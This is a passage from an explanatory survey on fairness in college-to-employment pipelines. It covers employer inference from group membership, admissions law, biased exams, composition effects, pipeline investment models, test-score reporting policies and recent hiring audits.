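*Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (2020), by Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, constructs rules for selecting a cohort that remain fair under many different ways of scoring its members later, which is a closer counterpart to a range of hiring costs. Its standard is that similar individuals should face similar distributions of outcomes, so it does not require the two groups' posteriors to match. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (2020), by Garg, Li and Monachou, measures the gap in chances between equally skilled students from different groups, but only at admission, and its model assumes both groups have the same distribution of skill. The approximate question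 therefore remains largely open for an employer who uses group membership to interpret grades.

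## Applying the result to real admissions, hiring and other pipelines

The theorems assume that employers use group membership, that the college may treat groups differently, and that exams and grades are equally accurate for everyone. The impossibility result does not hold if employers don't use group membership. Each assumption needs checking before anyone applies the results to a real system.

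### Do employers use group membership?

US employers cannot legally do what the employer in the model does, at least with race or sex. *PopResume* (2026), a paper on AI résumé screening, explains that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex and national origin. An employer that required higher grades from Black graduates than from white graduates would break the law even if its statistics were accurate.

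If employers obey the law and cannot guess a graduate's group from anything else, they have to treat graduates with the same grade alike, so IGM holds at every hiring cost. If the college also uses a common admissions threshold, students of the same type have the same chance at both stages, so equal opportunity holds too. In the running example, with equally large groups and a threshold of 1, the employer would require a grade of about 0.54 from everyone. A student of type 1 would have a 34% chance of a job in either group, instead of 40% in one and 22% in the other.

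The employer would still hire the groups at different rates, about 78% of graduates from the group with mean 1 and 61% from the group with mean 0. The ratio of these rates is 0.78, just under the "four-fifths" benchmark that US regulators use as a sign of adverse impact. Under the disparate impact doctrine, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately disadvantages a protected group and the employer cannot show a business need for it. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes this doctrine as the legal response to statistical discrimination. So even an employer that ignores group membership might have to justify its grade requirement.

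Many employers take an applicant's group into account. Farajollahzadeh, Lee and colleagues, in *Why the Rooney Rule Fumbles*, cite a 2017 meta-analysis of field experiments by Quillian and colleagues, which found no change in racial discrimination in hiring over time. But discrimination can have sources other than the kind of inference in the model. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) found discrimination against Black applicants in a set of hiring decisions, with especially large effects in a cluster made up almost entirely of applicants for sales jobs. The paper links this to the amount of customer contact in such jobs, which suggests prejudice at least as much as a judgment about ability. The University of Pennsylvania experiment in which leaving out a GPA helped men but not women is closer to the model, because employers seem to have made different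 assumptions about the missing GPA depending on the applicant's gender.

Aggregate data can also hide disparities. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found that an algorithm's recommendations had an adverse impact on Black applicants at 10.62% of positions, and about 31% of Black applicants had applied to at least one of these positions. Grouping the positions by occupation hid the adverse impact in almost every occupation.

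### May the college treat groups differently?

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The ruling means colleges cannot set separate admission thresholds for racial groups. When a college reports grades and knows the hiring cost, both of the designs that can meet a fairness goal need separate thresholds, so they are ruled out too. A college can still set one high threshold for everyone and not report grades, because that design does not use group membership.

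*Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) reports that the Court agreed in October 2026 to hear a case about four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. A group of parents argues that the district designed its race-neutral policy to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans. A lower court dismissed the case because Asian Americans' share of admitted students was at least as large as their share of applicants. The justices will decide whether a group has to show disproportionate harm to prove that a race-neutral policy is intentionally discriminatory. They had turned away two similar cases since 2023, according to Law360's *Supreme Court To Tackle Admissions Bias Circuit Split*. A ruling for the parents could expose a college to a lawsuit if it chose a common threshold or a grading policy for its effect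 on racial groups.

The groups in the model need not be racial, though. Kannan and colleagues mention socio-economic groups, and family income is not a protected characteristic under Title VII. A college could admit poorer students at a lower threshold, and an employer that knew their background could legally take it into account. The theorems may therefore apply more directly to class than to race. *Quotas for scholarship recipients* (2025) studied a policy of this kind and found that the quotas had a "weak but robust effect" on final admission for students in the general track. That result does not show whether employers later offset the policy.

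A ban on using group membership can also make it harder to correct for a test that works less well for one group. Blum and colleagues discuss this problem in their screening model. Suppose every qualified applicant from one group passes a test but only 80% of those from another do. A firm that cannot use group membership could equalize qualified applicants' chances only by advancing people at the same rate whether they pass or fail, which makes the test useless.

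### Are the exams and grades unbiased?

Kannan and colleagues assume that exam scores are unbiased across groups, and point out that employers would respond very differently if they were not. If an exam understated one group's ability and employers knew it, admission would be stronger evidence of ability for students from that group.

A biased exam can remove the employer's reason to discriminate while making outcomes much less equal. In the running example with a common threshold of 1, suppose the exam understates the scores of the mean-0 group by about 1.36 points. The employer then requires a grade of 0.16 from both groups, so IGM holds. But the college admits only about 5% of the mean-0 group, down from 24%, and a type 1 student in that group sees their chance of a job fall from 22% to 7%.

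Kannan and colleagues cite *The Dynamics of Discrimination* (2017) by Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg as evidence that such effects are real. In that field experiment, users of an online platform rated posts from accounts with randomly assigned genders and track records. Among accounts with no track record, women received worse ratings than men, but women with a series of good ratings did better than men with the same record. One explanation is that users thought a woman had needed to meet a higher standard to earn those ratings.

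The model also leaves out what students learn at college and how admissions policies affect later applicants. In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), Chouldechova and Roth note that a lower bar for one group might raise its qualifications over time, because more of its children would grow up with college-educated parents and students would have more reason to prepare if college seemed within reach. A policy that makes employers more skeptical of today's graduates could still narrow the gap in the next generation.

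Kannan and colleagues list other simplifications. Real employers value several skills, which change over time. Many also care about fairness or diversity, and this could matter a lot. For example, with a common threshold of 1, an employer with a hiring cost of 1 would require the same grade from both groups if it put an extra value of about 0.38 on hiring someone from the mean-0 group. Kannan and colleagues also acknowledge that their version of equal opportunity does not try to correct past injustice. A corrective standard might give students from a disadvantaged group a better chance than equally able students from the other group.

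Despite these limitations, Roth and his co-authors expect their negative results "to persist in more complex models". Roth was more cautious in his survey with Chouldechova, published in October 2018, two months after the preprint. He and Chouldechova mention the paper among several attempts to model the wider effects of decisions, and call the predictions of most such models "brittle to the specific modeling assumptions made".

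The two statements are compatible if one is about exact fairness and the other about detailed predictions. Adding complications to the model will rarely make two different groups exactly equal. But the model's prediction of which group needs the higher threshold, and by how much, is fragile, and unequal variances alone can reverse it. The negative results also do not hold for employers that ignore group, which is an important exception to the expectation that they will persist. A college could reasonably take the paper as a warning that employers may react to its policy, but should not use the paper to set thresholds.

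### Unfairness without a reaction from employers

Pipelines can also be unfair when nobody reacts to an earlier decision. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) showed in *Fairness Under Composition* that decisions that are fair separately can be unfair together. Suppose two colleges each admit 75% of applicants from each of two groups. Everyone in group B has a 75% chance at each college, while the same half of group A is certain to get into both and the other half has a 50% chance at each. If everyone applies to both colleges, 93.75% of group B get at least one offer, compared with 87.5% of group A.

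If applicants instead had to pass two stages with the same odds, 62.5% of group A would get through, compared with 56.25% of group B. In both cases, the groups have the same average chance at each step, but those chances are spread differently within each group.

*Fair Pipelines* describes another way that individually fair stages can produce an unfair result. If an interviewer judges résumés but the employer cares about skills, a skilled applicant who had no guidance on writing a résumé can be rejected, even if the interviewer treats equally good résumés alike.

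Neither problem arises in the college model with a common threshold. Both stages would be fair, separately and together, if the employer required the same grade from everyone. The unfairness arises because the employer uses a graduate's group to interpret their record.

This also means the employer can undo a change in admissions. Suppose the college lowers the threshold for the mean-0 group from 1 to 0. A type 1 student's chance of admission rises from 50% to 84%, but the employer now considers admission weaker evidence and raises the required grade from 1.16 to 1.65. Her chance of getting a job stays at about 22%. A type 2 student's chance of getting a job falls from 67% to 62%.

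If the stages simply combine badly, someone evaluating a policy can see the problem in data on how people move through the whole pipeline. But if employers react to the policy, data from before it can be misleading because the earlier hiring rates will no longer apply.

### Investing in every stage

The college in the original model can change only admissions and grading. *Pipeline Interventions* (2020), by Arunachaleswaran, Kannan, Roth and Ziani, considers a planner who can invest in every stage from early childhood to employment. Each stage has several possible positions, such as different kinds of school, and people move from one stage to the next with given probabilities. The final positions have rewards, such as salaries. The planner has a fixed budget for changing the probabilities, which in the basic version limits the total size of the changes.

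One possible goal is to maximize the average reward, but this can favor large groups over small ones. The planner can instead maximize the expected reward of the worst-off starting group:

maximize, within the budget, the minimum over j of Rᵀ Mₖ₋₁ ⋯ M₁ eⱼ

Here eⱼ represents starting in position j, each M contains the probabilities of moving from one stage to the next, and R lists the final rewards. The problem is difficult because the probabilities multiply. Better access to a good high school, for example, is worth more if its students have a good chance of getting into college.

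For a fixed number of positions per stage, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give an algorithm that gets as close to the best solution as the planner wants. It works backwards from the last stage, trying finely spaced ways of dividing the budget. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of stages and the precision required, but exponentially with the number of positions per stage. If the number of positions isn't fixed, even guaranteeing a fixed fraction of the best possible result for the worst-off group is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. This is true even for pipelines with a small, fixed number of stages.

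The model is this general because it leaves out the employer's reasoning. A person's chance of moving on depends only on her current position, so two graduates in the same position have the same prospects wherever they started. Hiring probabilities stay the same when admissions change, unless the planner pays to change them. The model can therefore help a planner decide where to spend money, but it can't predict how employers will respond to a change in admissions.

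### When more information is fairer

Withholding grades can help in the original model, but hiding test scores can have the opposite effect. *Best vs. All* (2021), by Kannan, Niu, Roth and colleagues, compares letting students who take an admissions test more than once submit only their best score with requiring them to submit every score.

Their model has two equally able groups, but only students in the better-resourced group can retake the test. Students are either high or low ability, and the test classifies each correctly with the same probability. If that probability is 80% and students report only their best score, a high-ability student who can retake the test has a 96% chance of admission, compared with 80% for one who cannot. For low-ability students, the chances are 36% and 20%. These figures assume enough high-ability applicants for the college to admit everyone who reports a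 good score.

If students have to report every score, the college relies only on the first one. Some students may still retake the test, but in equilibrium the college learns nothing useful from their second scores. High-ability students in both groups then have an 80% chance of admission, and low-ability students have a 20% chance. The college benefits too, because a larger share of the students it admits are high-ability.

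In practice, some groups of students retake tests more often than others. The paper cites ACT figures showing that 34% of Hispanic students retook the test, compared with 49% of white and Asian students. The rate was 36% for students whose parents had not attended college and 62% for those with a parent educated beyond a bachelor's degree.

The two models support different policies because the groups differ in ability in one and in number of test attempts in the other. When the groups have different distributions of ability, withholding grades prevents an employer from interpreting the same grade differently for each group. In *Best vs. All*, the groups are equally able, and reporting only the best score hides the extra attempts that give one of them an advantage.

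### Recent studies of hiring pipelines

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited a public employment agency in Barcelona that uses a commercial platform to find candidates for employers. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies between 2017 and 2022, and seven stages from the employer's request to the final handoff. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant.

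But there were large gaps between women and men within the process. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the agency shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men. For full-time jobs the rates were 9.00% and 11.87%, while for part-time jobs the rate was slightly higher for women.

The audit shows how an overall figure can hide unequal treatment at individual stages, but it does not test the mechanism in the college model. The records do not include candidates' qualifications, so they cannot show whether equally able men and women had the same chances. The agency also does not systematically track what employers do with its shortlists. The platform lets staff filter candidates by sex and age, but there is no record of how often they do.

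Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, studied what happens when a firm shortlists equal numbers of men and women. They used records of about 799,000 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology companies to estimate how closely screeners and hiring managers agree, and then simulated the policy. For jobs with mostly male applicants, women made up 31% of applicants, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of finalists. In engineering and technical jobs, the figures were 23%, 50% and 36%.

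Women's share falls after the shortlist even though the simulated managers apply the same standard to everyone. To shortlist equal numbers of women and men, the firm has to accept women with lower screening scores on average, and managers tend to value some of the same things as the screeners. Parasurama and Ipeirotis assume that the policy does not change how managers behave. If managers reasoned like the employer in the college model, they would hold women to a higher standard under the policy, and the share of women among finalists would fall further.

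The model by Farajollahzadeh and colleagues is closer to the one by Kannan and colleagues, because the firm does use group to interpret scores. Farajollahzadeh and colleagues were interested in the Rooney Rule, which the National Football League adopted in 2003 to require teams to interview at least one minority candidate for head coach. In their model, two groups are equally able, but pre-interview scores are less informative for one of them. A firm that can interview only some applicants may hire fewer people from that group even if it interviews equal numbers from both. Unlike the employer in the college model, this firm learns a candidate's value in the interview, so it has no reason to consider group in its final decision.

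Farajollahzadeh and colleagues cite NFL data from 2015 to 2022 in which Black candidates received about a third of the interviews but only 8 of the 56 open positions. These figures fit their explanation, but they would also fit prejudice or interviews that teams held only to comply with the rule.
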